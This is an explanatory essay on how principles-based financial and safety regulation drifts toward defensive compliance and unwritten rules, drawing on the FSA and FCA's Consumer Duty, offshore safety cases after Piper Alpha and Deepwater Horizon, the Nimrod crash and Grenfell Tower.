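Principles-based supervision would have faced a serious difficulty in 2006. The International Monetary Fund reported that April that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient, and most bankers, regulators and shareholders agreed. A supervisor who asked RBS to show that its risks were under control would probably have shared the assumptions behind the bank's answer, whereas a firm limit on total borrowing would have applied whatever the supervisor believed.

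## How does principles-based regulation drift toward defensive compliance?

The FSA largely accepted RBS's own assurances that its risks were under control. Firms that sold to the public, by contrast, often deferred to the FSA. It had left them to work out what fair treatment meant, and many of them tried to find out exactly what it would accept. If enough firms do this, a regime that is principles-based on paper can work like a rulebook, although much of that rulebook is unwritten and nobody consulted on it.

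### The steps from principle to rulebook

The drift starts with interpretive risk. Firms that might misinterpret a principle ask the regulator for guidance, and Black describes a permanent argument over how much it should give. Firms don't want to do the regulator's job, while regulators don't want to become "unpaid consultants". The FSA's guidance on Treating Customers Fairly was so scattered that firms worried they had missed something, and compliance staff and their lawyers searched every speech for hints that the FSA had changed its approach.

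Firms then begin to treat guidance as binding. The FSA tried to avoid this when it offered to "confirm" guidance that trade associations had written. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, and the FSA promised not to use it as a "sword" against firms that did something else. But those other firms lost the protection, and if a customer lost money, they would have to explain why their own method was just as good. Firms also had some reason to doubt the promise, because the FSA had already penalised Nationwide partly for not following a report that was never formal guidance.

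Consultants make firms more alike. Large firms such as Deloitte and PwC sold systems for Treating Customers Fairly, as did smaller specialists, trainers and law firms. They carried one client's practices to the next without naming the client. Their products differed in detail but were similar at the core, partly because clients found familiar products reassuring. Black mentions anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive models. If every firm in such a race aims to spend 10% more than last year's average, spending rises by 61% in five years, even if nobody has found a new way in which customers are losing out.

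When Black wrote, nobody had studied in detail how firms carried out Treating Customers Fairly, so the claim that consultants made their practices converge is an informed guess. It rests partly on what consultants had done elsewhere, such as helping to turn COSO, an American framework for internal controls, into a standard way of managing risk in companies and public bodies.

Supervisors can also create rules without writing them down. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not specify how much of a company the public must be able to buy when the company joined, but in practice the Exchange looked for at least 10% of the share capital. According to Black, officials may adopt such a threshold because it saves them from thinking through every case afresh and helps them treat firms consistently, or because they have made a policy choice that they never put into the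 rules.

Someone who had only read the rules would not have known about the 10% test. It caused little trouble because AIM companies had to retain a nominated adviser to explain what the rules meant, and these advisers knew about the test. When outsiders arrived who didn't share the market's unspoken understandings, AIM had to spell some of them out, which it did in 2007.

Black treats these as tendencies that can occur independently, so they need not follow a fixed order. AIM, for example, had an unwritten threshold but no consultancy boom like the one around Treating Customers Fairly.

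### Why standards turn into rules

Lawyers have noticed the same pattern in courts. Schauer (2005) named it "rulification" in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, explains it with a fairground sign that reads "Must be mature enough to ride". Suppose the operator turns away a twelve-year-old, admits a similar thirteen-year-old, and later decides that anyone who pushes into the queue is too immature to ride. If each decision binds the next operator, people can soon predict who will get on, even though the sign hasn't changed.

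Coenen's rule emerges as a by-product of deciding cases. Schauer was more interested in deliberate efforts, in which officials given an open-ended standard borrow rules from elsewhere or invent three- or four-part tests. He also observed that officials soften precise rules when applying them, so rules and standards tend to converge in practice.

Coenen argues that moving towards precision is easier than moving away from it, at least in a hierarchy of courts. A lower court that adds detail to "mature enough" contradicts nobody, but one that admits someone an inch too short under "at least five feet tall" has to explain why it is departing from the rule. Something similar probably happens inside a regulator. A junior supervisor who applies the usual threshold needs no excuse, while one who makes an exception may have to defend it.

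Coenen calls rulification "common and unobjectionable", and there is a good case for this view. Convergence makes principles predictable, which reduces the interpretive risk that caused the trouble. It can also spread good practice. The FSA saw inside many firms and published examples of good and poor work, which let a small firm learn from others without paying for its own research. In the Australian nursing homes, raters agreed more closely after comparing notes.

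But a court publishes its reasons, and a higher court can overrule it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a Florida court's checklist of the records needed to show that a police dog could reliably detect drugs, and told the state court to consider all the circumstances instead. A consultant's checklist isn't reviewed this way unless the regulator seeks it out, and a threshold that supervisors have never written down is even harder to challenge.

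The value of convergence also depends on the practice firms converge on. RBS's checks on ABN AMRO were poor, but they matched what other bidders did. Copying the best firms is sensible when firms understand a hazard well, but when they don't, they may all buy a system that misses the same problem.

### What changes inside the firm

Compliance staff have a harder job under principles than under rules, because a sales director can always argue about what a principle means, and a compliance officer needs enough standing to win. Black cites a PwC survey in which 30% of financial institutions said their board's failure to fully accept or understand the compliance role was a significant obstacle. Over 40% said their systems for operational risk, which includes compliance and legal risk, were much less developed than those for market or credit risk.

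Black calls the result the internal management paradox, in which principles can strengthen a compliance department that is already strong but overload a weak one. The survey shows that many departments were weak, but it doesn't show that principles made them worse. Black also reads the wider research on internal compliance as implying that the form of the rules is irrelevant to whether firms develop good systems, but this reading is based only on the fact that those studies never discuss the form of the rules.

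A compliance officer who can't win an argument about fairness may still be able to insist that someone complete a form, which is probably one reason records become a compliance department's main product. Supervisors can also inspect records, whereas good judgement often leaves little evidence.

*The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) describes the wider change as a shift from primary to secondary risk management. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are badly wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that professionals and organisations were putting more and more of their effort into managing secondary risks.

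He gives two examples from Britain. The press expected accountants and lawyers to respond to new money-laundering regulations by sending the authorities a wave of "defensive" reports to protect themselves. University staff had also made student references so bland that employers hired consultants to investigate candidates instead. When people protect themselves this way, they can make their work useless, since employers learn little from a reference that avoids saying anything risky.

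Power doesn't fault individuals for avoiding blame, because it is rational for each of them, and anyone who stops alone takes on a risk that their colleagues still avoid. He also considers the objection that for a firm whose main asset is its reputation, the secondary risk is the primary one. This is a fair point about the firm's owners, but it doesn't help a customer whose adviser is focused on protecting the firm.

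Power's lecture offers examples rather than measurements, and it doesn't single out principles. He thinks it matters little whether a requirement comes from a law, a voluntary code or an in-house procedure. One of his main targets is America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. It requires directors to assess their company's financial controls and auditors to report on the assessment. Defensive compliance can therefore grow under rules as well as principles. Principles add uncertainty about what will count as a breach, which gives people another reason to protect themselves.

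Principles may also change how firms think about breaking the law. Black describes compliance staff under principles as managers of interpretive risk, who must accept some chance of being wrong. Consultants advised firms to decide how much of that risk they would tolerate and what it would cost to reduce it. They warned that a very cautious firm could end up with an internal manual longer than the FSA's rulebook. This advice is reasonable for a firm that doesn't know what a principle requires, but a firm that does know can use the same calculation to weigh its chance of getting caught, and so, in Black's words, "non-compliance becomes an option".

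### Weak and punitive enforcement

Black's enforcement paradox makes it difficult for a regulator to stop the drift by changing how it enforces principles. Firms stop taking a principle seriously if the regulator rarely enforces it, but they demand detailed rules to protect themselves if the regulator punishes every mistake.

Weak enforcement is a particular risk under principles-based regulation because the regulator depends on firms accepting its interpretation of the principles. An inspector who says that a system of work is unsafe may face a long argument, and may lose it if politicians or the regulator's own board don't support tough action. Firms can also argue that the regulator has seen their conduct for years and never objected.

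After firms had missold personal pensions for years, the FSA's predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, ordered them to review their past sales. It relied on broad requirements that advisers know their customers and give suitable advice, and firms accused it of acting retrospectively. The Board went ahead because it was determined and had some political backing, but Black doubts that every regulator in its position would have done the same.

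Almendares and Gilbert (2021) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that a vague standard can increase compliance by hiding how little capacity the state has to enforce it. A firm that breaks a speed limit every day without a fine learns that nobody is checking, but when its conduct goes unpunished under a vague standard, it can't tell whether the regulator missed the conduct or thought it was acceptable.

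Firms can become defensive even when penalties are rare if they respond to the penalties they imagine. The FSA's experience is consistent with this. Its total fines fell sharply in 2007/08, while firms were objecting strongly to the uncertainty of its enforcement policy.

### The Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis, Britain made individual executives more accountable through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a shift away from collective responsibility. It began with banks in March 2016, and the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* gives December 2018 as the start for insurers and December 2019 for most other firms. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's two successors.)

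Regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of the business. The "reasonable steps" standard is a principle applied to a named person. Power's argument suggests this should make managers more careful about both the hazard and their own records, since the manager bears the blame while the firm pays for the paperwork.

The official evidence covers the first effect much better than the second. The other successor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, evaluated the regime in December 2020. Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that the authority concluded that senior people were taking more responsibility and that firms and the regulator could hold individuals to account more easily. About 95% of surveyed firms reported a positive effect.

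Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that only 120 of the roughly 1,500 firms the Authority regulates took part. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the bigger problem is that firms were answering their own regulator's survey about a regime that lets it punish their executives. Everyone Reid interviewed wanted to remain anonymous. The 95% measures what firms told the regulator and is only indirect evidence of how managers behaved.

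Maxwell (2020), in *UK banks, insurers, fear senior manager regime inhibits diverse hiring*, reports that some firms thought the regime might lead to similar candidates being promoted repeatedly. This concern fits the account of defensive behaviour, since a board worried about approval has an obvious reason to prefer someone who resembles the last person the regulator approved. However, the concern does not show how often such appointments happened.

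The government later accepted that the regime was more burdensome than necessary. In *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), HM Treasury promised to reduce the burden without undermining high standards. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and regulators planned to consult on a second set later in the year.

### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty is a closer test because it succeeded Treating Customers Fairly. The FCA introduced it in July 2023, requiring firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and hoped it would make some detailed rules unnecessary. Martinez, in *FCA launches review to simplify financial services rulebook after Consumer Duty*, describes a review that the FCA began a year later to find rules that overlapped with the Duty and could be removed.

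Three years after the Duty began, the FCA's *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, reported evidence that firms in some areas were applying the Duty "more widely, and more intensively, than intended". The problem was worst in wholesale markets and in long distribution chains, where several firms stand between the maker of a product and the customer. The FCA also reported better conduct by firms and more confidence among consumers.

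This is the best official support for the drift in Britain, since regulators rarely say that firms are complying too much. But the consultation's summary doesn't quantify either the excess or the improvement in conduct. The FCA also had reasons to listen to the industry. The Chancellor had asked it to work with wholesale firms on their concerns, and it presents the changes as support for economic growth and competitiveness. *Consumer Duty*, a summary by the law firm TLT, says the overreach led to cost, complexity and uncertainty "without clear consumer benefit". That is plausible, but it is also what the affected firms would say.

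*FCA removes non-UK business from Consumer Duty* (Simons, 2026) reports that the FCA wanted clearer boundaries so that businesses would not have to show that the Duty didn't apply to them. A file showing that the Duty doesn't apply can protect the firm but seems unlikely to help the customer.

There is firmer evidence that guidance piles up. MoneyAge's *FCA outlines action plan in Consumer Duty rule review* reports that the FCA plans to retire more than 100 pages of outdated guidance and withdraw hundreds of supervisory publications. According to the FCA's *Consumer Duty requirements review*, it finished removing references to Treating Customers Fairly from parts of the Handbook only in the second quarter of 2026. Firms could therefore have been unsure for almost three years under the Duty how much the old guidance still mattered.

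Meanwhile, the FCA issued new guidance for smaller firms in February. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA updates Consumer Duty board reports webpage* (2026) describes its suggestion that a firm without its own audit department might ask a knowledgeable "critical friend" for impartial feedback and help with informal benchmarking. The guidance also covered documenting who is responsible for the Duty. The advice is sensible, but a nervous firm could easily read it as a list of things to have ready for an inspection, and benchmarking is one way firms become alike. In October, Professional Adviser's *FCA small firms guide to help businesses respond in 'proportionate' way* (2026) reported that the FCA would also publish a guide for small advice firms.

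The FCA proposes to reduce overuse of the Duty partly through rules. According to CMS's *CP 26/23 Consumer Duty scope and proportionality*, the FCA would generally limit the Duty to customers who usually live in the UK, judged by their address, and would add rules and guidance on which activities count. A rule about who is covered differs from a rule about how to treat them, even if adding it looks like another turn of the same cycle. An address test could spare a firm from arguing about whether it owes the Duty, but the firm would still have to decide what a good outcome is for the customers the Duty covers.

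An overly cautious firm may also refuse to help customers. In December 2026 the FCA published final rules and guidance to make it easier to advise people on a single decision instead of their whole finances. The FCA's *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions* (2026) says the changes will give firms the "confidence" to offer more help to hundreds of thousands of people. This implies firms had been holding back, though detailed advice rules may have caused this as much as the Duty did.

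Wraight (2026), in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, notes that the changes take effect on 2 June 2027 and come with a joint statement involving the Financial Ombudsman, which settles customers' complaints. Black notes that a court, a regulator or an ombudsman may have the final say on what a principle means, depending on where the dispute ends up. A firm that has satisfied the FCA may therefore still worry that the Ombudsman will uphold a complaint against it.

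The FCA has promised an update on the benefits of its simplification work but had not published one by its June 2026 progress report. Insurance could provide a good test of Black's account. *FCA cuts 'red tape' for insurers and brokers* (Araullo, 2025) reports that the FCA gave insurers more discretion over how often they review products and how much training their staff complete. If most insurers use that discretion, the fear of guessing wrong is probably weaker than Black suggests. If they keep the old review dates and training hours even for simple products that rarely cause complaints, they will be treating a rule the FCA has relaxed as if it were still in force.

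## Do goal-setting safety regimes prevent accidents?

Britain began moving workplace safety from detailed rules to broad duties more than thirty years before the FSA's 2007 policy paper, so industrial safety offers a much longer record than finance. The change began with a committee under Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who had run the nationalised coal industry. In 1972 it reported that Britain had "too much law". *Reflections on Robens*, from History of Occupational Safety and Health, lists nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. Recent regulations had taken five years on average to go from first draft to final text, and one had taken fifteen.

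The committee thought this mass of law encouraged apathy, because employers and workers came to see safety as the government's job. It wanted the people who create risks to be mainly responsible for managing them. The small number of inspectors was also a practical argument for this. Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work* records a peer quoting the chief inspector of factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or one for every 310.

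A shortage of inspectors is also a problem for broad duties, because judging a factory's own arrangements takes longer than checking a guard rail. If inspectors rarely visited, we can learn little from accidents about whether the rules were too detailed. Baldwin, who sorted firms by their willingness and knowledge, called the committee's view of rules and enforcement "distorted", according to Health & Safety Matters' *Let's never stop being 'starry eyed' about safety and health*.

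### What "reasonably practicable" means

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator the Act created, also refers to reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and it considers that the two phrases call for the same tests.

The main test comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* quotes the judge, who weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion" between them. SHP points out that the case was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and that it predates the Act.

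UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's guidance, turns this into arithmetic. A firm may reject a safety measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

where the factor is some number above one that depends on the circumstances. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that a firm should deduct its own savings, such as lower repair bills, from the cost. For offshore work, HSE valued a life at £1 million and generally used a factor of six, according to the American law professor Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*.

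Suppose that an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A better shutdown system would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years. It would save an average of 20 × (0.001 − 0.0002) × 25 = 0.4 lives, worth £400,000 at £1 million per life. If the system costs £3.3 million and saves the owner £300,000 in expected repairs, the net cost is £3 million, or 7.5 times the benefit. These figures are invented, apart from the value of a life.

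The owner can refuse to install the system if the factor is six, but must install it if the factor is ten. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any net cost above £400,000, so the law favours safety heavily, but the Act doesn't specify the factor that determines how heavily.

The answer also depends on the estimated risk. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000, and the system would cut it to 1 in 2,500, the benefit doubles, the ratio falls to 3.75, and the owner must install the system under either factor. Nobody can tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 1,000 by watching one plant for a few years, so an owner who would rather not pay has some room to choose the lower estimate.

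Most employers never do this calculation. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says the average employer isn't even expected to read it. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors can decide the great majority of cases by comparing a firm's precautions with established good practice, which HSE works out with employers, unions and others. So where good practice is established, the vague duty works much like a set of rules. Firms and inspectors use formal calculation for high hazards and for complex or novel situations, although probabilities are hardest to estimate when the hazard is novel.

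### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha restarted a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its pressure relief valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The fire then broke open pipelines from neighbouring platforms, which fed it more gas, and 167 people died.

Department of Energy inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. Steinzor quotes Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, as finding these inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". Cullen accepted that the inspectorate was short of staff and guidance, but he doubted whether this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. An inspector who samples equipment for a day may find a corroded valve but is unlikely to discover that one shift doesn't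 tell the next which valves are missing.

Cullen also thought the regulations were out of date and prescribed solutions when they should have set objectives. He warned of "a danger that compliance takes precedence over wider safety considerations" (quoted in Bud's Offshore Energy). His report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately, according to Barrell (1992). The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE from the Department of Energy, which had also been responsible for promoting oil production (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

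The main new instrument was the safety case. Regulations made in 1992 required one for every offshore installation, and after November 1995 nobody could legally operate an installation until HSE had accepted its case. Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, describes what an operator has to submit:

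- a description of the installation, its surroundings and the work done there
- the company's system for managing safety, including who is in command and how it checks critical equipment
- the hazards that could cause a major accident, the methods used to assess them and the controls chosen
- arrangements for fire, explosion, evacuation and rescue
- a summary of how workers' safety representatives took part

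Most safety cases run to several hundred pages. HSE's specialists ask for more detail or better reasons where they aren't persuaded, and charge the operator for their time. Once HSE has accepted the case, the operator must by law follow it and review it at least every five years.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that, in the first assessments, HSE had by March 1995 raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent it. In a sample of all the issues raised, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and 15% management systems. Operators responded with new equipment, better fire protection for escape routes and more thorough analysis. But time was short, and HSE accepted many cases based on improvements that operators had promised but not yet made, according to Oil &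 Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*.

The "goal-setting" regulations set no target for accidents. The Transportation Research Board calls them management-based because an operator complies if its analysis is sound and it carries out its plans, even if an explosion later occurs. Specific requirements also remain under the broad ones. For example, the regulations require a means of evacuation, and an official code of practice suggests enough enclosed lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify another standard. When HSE surveyed managers in the 1990s, their main worry about the new regime was a return to prescription through codes like this one.

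### What happened to the accident record?

HSE's most favourable figure comes from 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough data to estimate the risk before and after planned improvements. The improvements were expected to cut deaths across all 13 from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%, with three old platforms accounting for 82% of the reduction. These are the operators' own predictions rather than a count of deaths avoided, and a company seeking acceptance of its safety case has an obvious reason to show that its plans will work.

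Some of the improvement would have happened without the safety case regulations. Companies had checked 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them by November 1991, a year before the government made those regulations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY*. The shock of the disaster contributed, and part of the credit may also belong to a detailed rule on these valves that came into force in 1989.

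HSE's researchers tried to separate these causes by asking 21 companies what had shaped their safety management systems. Nine named the regulations as a direct influence, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report. Companies that read the report knew the regulations were coming, so even these two influences are hard to separate. Between Piper Alpha and the end of 1995, the industry spent an estimated £2.3–2.6 billion on improvements, of which the researchers attributed about £1.2–1.4 billion to the safety case regulations.

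Oil and gas leaks should be a better guide than disasters, because they are far more common and any of them could start a fire. But no comparable figures exist for the years before the reform, because HSE began its detailed database of leaks only in the early 1990s, following another of Cullen's recommendations. The later figures also vary widely from year to year. HSE counted 61 major or significant leaks in 2008/09, the lowest total up to then, and 85 the following year. Norway, which adopted a similar regime after a rig capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people, combines leaks, fires and other warning signs into one index. Its regulator estimates that the risk of a major accident halved in about a decade, but that decade came long after the reform, so the index can't show what the reform achieved.

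The absence of another Piper Alpha is weaker evidence that Britain's reforms worked than it seems. Steinzor's history of British offshore disasters begins with the Sea Gem, a rig that collapsed in 1965, 23 years before Piper Alpha, and killed 13 people. If disasters struck at random once every 23 years on average, Britain would have had about a 38% chance of avoiding another one between July 1988 and January 2011, when Steinzor wrote, even if the reforms had done nothing.

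Comparisons between countries have the same difficulty. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said the death rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times that in the North Sea, according to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*. The Transportation Research Board reports an average of nearly four deaths a year in American waters for 2009–2016 and 0.7 a year in British waters for 2007–2015. But only the American figure includes helicopter crashes, and neither is adjusted for the number of workers. The eleven deaths on Deepwater Horizon make up about a third of the American total.

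Injuries are more common than major accidents, and Steinzor uses figures from a drilling contractors' association to argue that American and European waters differ less than people claim. In 2009 contractors worked almost the same number of hours in each region, and in each they reported 72 injuries that kept someone off work or put them on restricted duties. The injuries that kept someone off work numbered 32 in American waters and 48 in European waters. However, injuries that needed medical treatment were about 28% more frequent per hour in American waters over 2007–2009. Companies reported the figures voluntarily and nobody audited them. Ordinary injuries are also a poor guide to the risk of explosions, since a crew that rarely slips on deck may still be neglecting a valve.

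Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who favours safety cases, accepts that there are far too few major accidents to compare regimes by counting them. Others have still drawn firm conclusions. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in a review of her paper, replied that published data for the North Sea and elsewhere do not support this. The Transportation Research Board found that officials, companies and unions around the North Sea all believed regulatory reform there had reduced the risk. They may well be right, but the reform changed the regulator, its staff and its independence along with the wording of the law, and the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

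### American regulation and Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling until 2010, relied mostly on detailed rules about matters such as how to cement a well and the colour of warning signs for poisonous gas. Inspectors flew out by helicopter and worked through a checklist.

In April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of a well they were drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and about five million barrels of oil escaped. Investigators criticised the rules for treating hazards one at a time, when serious accidents often result from a combination of small failures. Deep wells also differed so much that a rule suited to one might miss the main danger at another.

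The agency had already concluded from its own accident reports that the detailed rules did not ensure good communication between operators and contractors or systematic analysis of hazards. In 2006 it proposed requiring every operator to run a safety management system, but the government did not finish the rule until six months after the explosion. The agency also awarded oil leases, which gave it a conflict of interest much like the one at Britain's Department of Energy before Piper Alpha. Deepwater Horizon is therefore evidence against detailed rules when the regulator enforcing them is slow and has a conflict of interest.

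The new rule soon led to paperwork too. Officials at the agency's successor said that operators often adopted standard programmes instead of writing ones to fit their installations, and seemed more interested in the documents than in using them. The successor at first let companies audit themselves, but later had to require outside auditors.

Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, argues that the Americans copied only part of the British model. Operators had to manage their hazards but did not have to persuade a regulator before starting work. The agency's director said it would carry out "very few audits" itself, so that companies would stay focused on their own safety. Hopkins thinks a safety case regime will almost certainly fail without a competent regulator to scrutinise the cases.

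The two countries' regulators used their staff very differently, as figures from the Transportation Research Board show.

| | United States, 2016 | United Kingdom, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Installations | About 2,100 platforms and 60 drilling rigs | About 300 production facilities and 20 mobile units |
| Staff | About 120 inspectors and 130 engineers | About 125 in the offshore division |
| Inspections | More than 20,000 | 135 planned |
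| Typical length | A few hours | Two or three days |
| Formal notices | Nearly 2,400 | 35 |

The United States had almost nine installations for each inspector or engineer, compared with fewer than three for each member of Britain's offshore division. To match the British ratio, the United States would have needed more than three times as many staff, though many Gulf platforms are small and some have no permanent crew.

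### Steinzor's case against importing safety cases

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, two industry groups recommended safety cases for the United States. Some companies later feared that safety cases would delay new wells, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). The presidential commission endorsed safety cases in January 2011. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* attacked the endorsement as a missed chance to set a higher standard. The article by Steinzor, then the Center's president, gives the fullest version of the objections.

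Outsiders can't check whether HSE accepts weak arguments in safety cases, because only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative can read a whole case. Even the National Academies committee could not see any of the cases HSE had approved. Confidentiality may help operators speak frankly to inspectors, but safety cases don't require it. A government could publish the main argument and withhold the commercial details.

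Steinzor also objects that Britain tolerates too much risk, because it accepts a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of death for a worker and, she says, asks operators to spend no more than about $1.5 million per life saved. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is an upper limit, and operators must still reduce risks below it as far as is reasonably practicable. If all of Britain's roughly 32,000 offshore workers in 2015 had faced that risk, about 32 deaths a year would be expected, compared with the recorded average of 0.7. The spending figure also omits the disproportion factor, which she describes elsewhere in the article and which multiplies that limit. With a factor of six, the limit is closer to $9.5 million.

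Her doubt that safety cases work from the "bottom up" is better supported. Since they rely on risk calculations, she expects experts far from the rig to write them. HSE's evaluation partly bears this out, as it found that companies often gave only the calculations to outside contractors. Its survey of 1,102 offshore workers also found that over a fifth thought HSE wrote the safety cases. Yet 72% said that having an accepted case made them more confident about how companies were managing risk, and that confidence is dangerous if the case is poor.

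Her most troubling evidence comes from HSE's own inspections of about 100 installations, published in 2007. More than half were in "poor" physical condition. The ventilation systems that should seal a crew's refuge against smoke and gas failed in some way in 64% of tests. Some operators had also written vague performance standards, or used the same standard on installations with different equipment. All of these installations needed an accepted safety case to operate, so the audit shows that a regulator can accept a safety case while the equipment it describes decays. It doesn't show that British platforms were worse than American ones, and HSE deserves some credit for publishing it.

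Steinzor would have the government require the best available fail-safe technology, publish compliance documents and impose strong civil and criminal liability. American law already required the government to mandate the "best available and safest" technologies offshore where they were affordable. Years later, according to the Transportation Research Board, officials had identified only a handful of candidates for further review. Regulators have to know which device is best before they can require it, and with new technology they often don't.

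### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The danger had been part of the design for decades, and the aircraft's recently completed safety case should have identified it.

The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his review in October 2009. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The company left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought that people at all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because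 it had flown for some thirty years, and so treated the task as paperwork.

Hopkins blames the lack of outside scrutiny, since the Air Force approved the safety case itself and no external regulator saw it. This is persuasive, although QinetiQ's part shows that appointing an independent reviewer isn't enough. The order of reasoning was also wrong, because a safety case requires people to argue that something is safe, and a team that already believes this will tend to look for supporting evidence. Offshore inspectors can counter that tendency by asking how the installation might fail, but nobody did so effectively for the Nimrod.

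Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having them written mainly by the people who operate the aircraft. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up a separate authority to regulate military flying.

### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It began in a kitchen and spread up the outside of the building through cladding that the landlord had added in a recent refurbishment. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

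English building law had no rule against such panels. In the 1980s the government had replaced detailed building regulations with short functional requirements, backed by official guidance. Outside walls had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position. The principle was sound, and the public inquiry concluded in 2019 that Grenfell's walls had breached it.

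Designers and builders relied on the guidance for the meaning of "adequately". For the outer surface of a tall building, the guidance accepted a rating called Class 0, which came from small-scale tests of how a product's surface behaves in a fire. A panel with thin aluminium faces could do well in these tests even if the plastic between them would feed a large fire. The guidance was less precise about the rest of the panel, including the plastic, and people in the industry disagreed about what it required.

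The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the government had known about the danger for years. A large test in 2001 had shown panels of this type burning violently, but officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance. In 2013, after an earlier fatal fire, a coroner called for a review of the guidance, but officials did not respond urgently. The inquiry blamed this partly on the drive to reduce regulation that dominated the department's thinking.

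Manufacturers took advantage of the weak tests. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed how badly they performed when bent into the shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it did not disclose. The inquiry called this "systematic dishonesty". It also found that the architect, the contractors and the council's building inspectors had all failed to check the materials properly, and that the people choosing the materials tended to think safety was someone else's responsibility.

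This is a worse version of the drift that Black described in finance, in which guidance becomes the working rulebook. People who trusted the guidance were less likely to ask whether the wall would burn, and the guidance gave manufacturers a fixed target. A more detailed rule based on the same rating would have had the same flaw. A plain ban on combustible material might have prevented the fire, since a builder could have applied it without interpreting "adequately". But someone would still have had to certify honestly that a product wasn't combustible.

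The government has since used both approaches. In December 2018 it banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England. The Building Safety Act 2022 then required those responsible for occupied residential towers to assess the risks of fire and structural failure and to prepare a safety case report for a new regulator. In 2024 the inquiry made 58 recommendations, including rewriting the guidance and adding a warning that following it does not guarantee compliance with the law. In February 2025 the government accepted 49 in full and nine in principle.

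### Who should write the rules that workers follow?

In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), which draws on accidents at the Texas City oil refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot, Hopkins argues that an instruction to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable is of little use to a designer choosing a panel or an operator watching a pressure gauge rise. The people who make the final decision need rules, he argues, even where the regime as a whole relies on judging risks. Companies already turn risk assessments into rules for many operating decisions. He thinks they should do the same for investment and design decisions, although this is more controversial. AMSJ's *Rules* summarises his view as a pendulum that had swung too far towards risk management.

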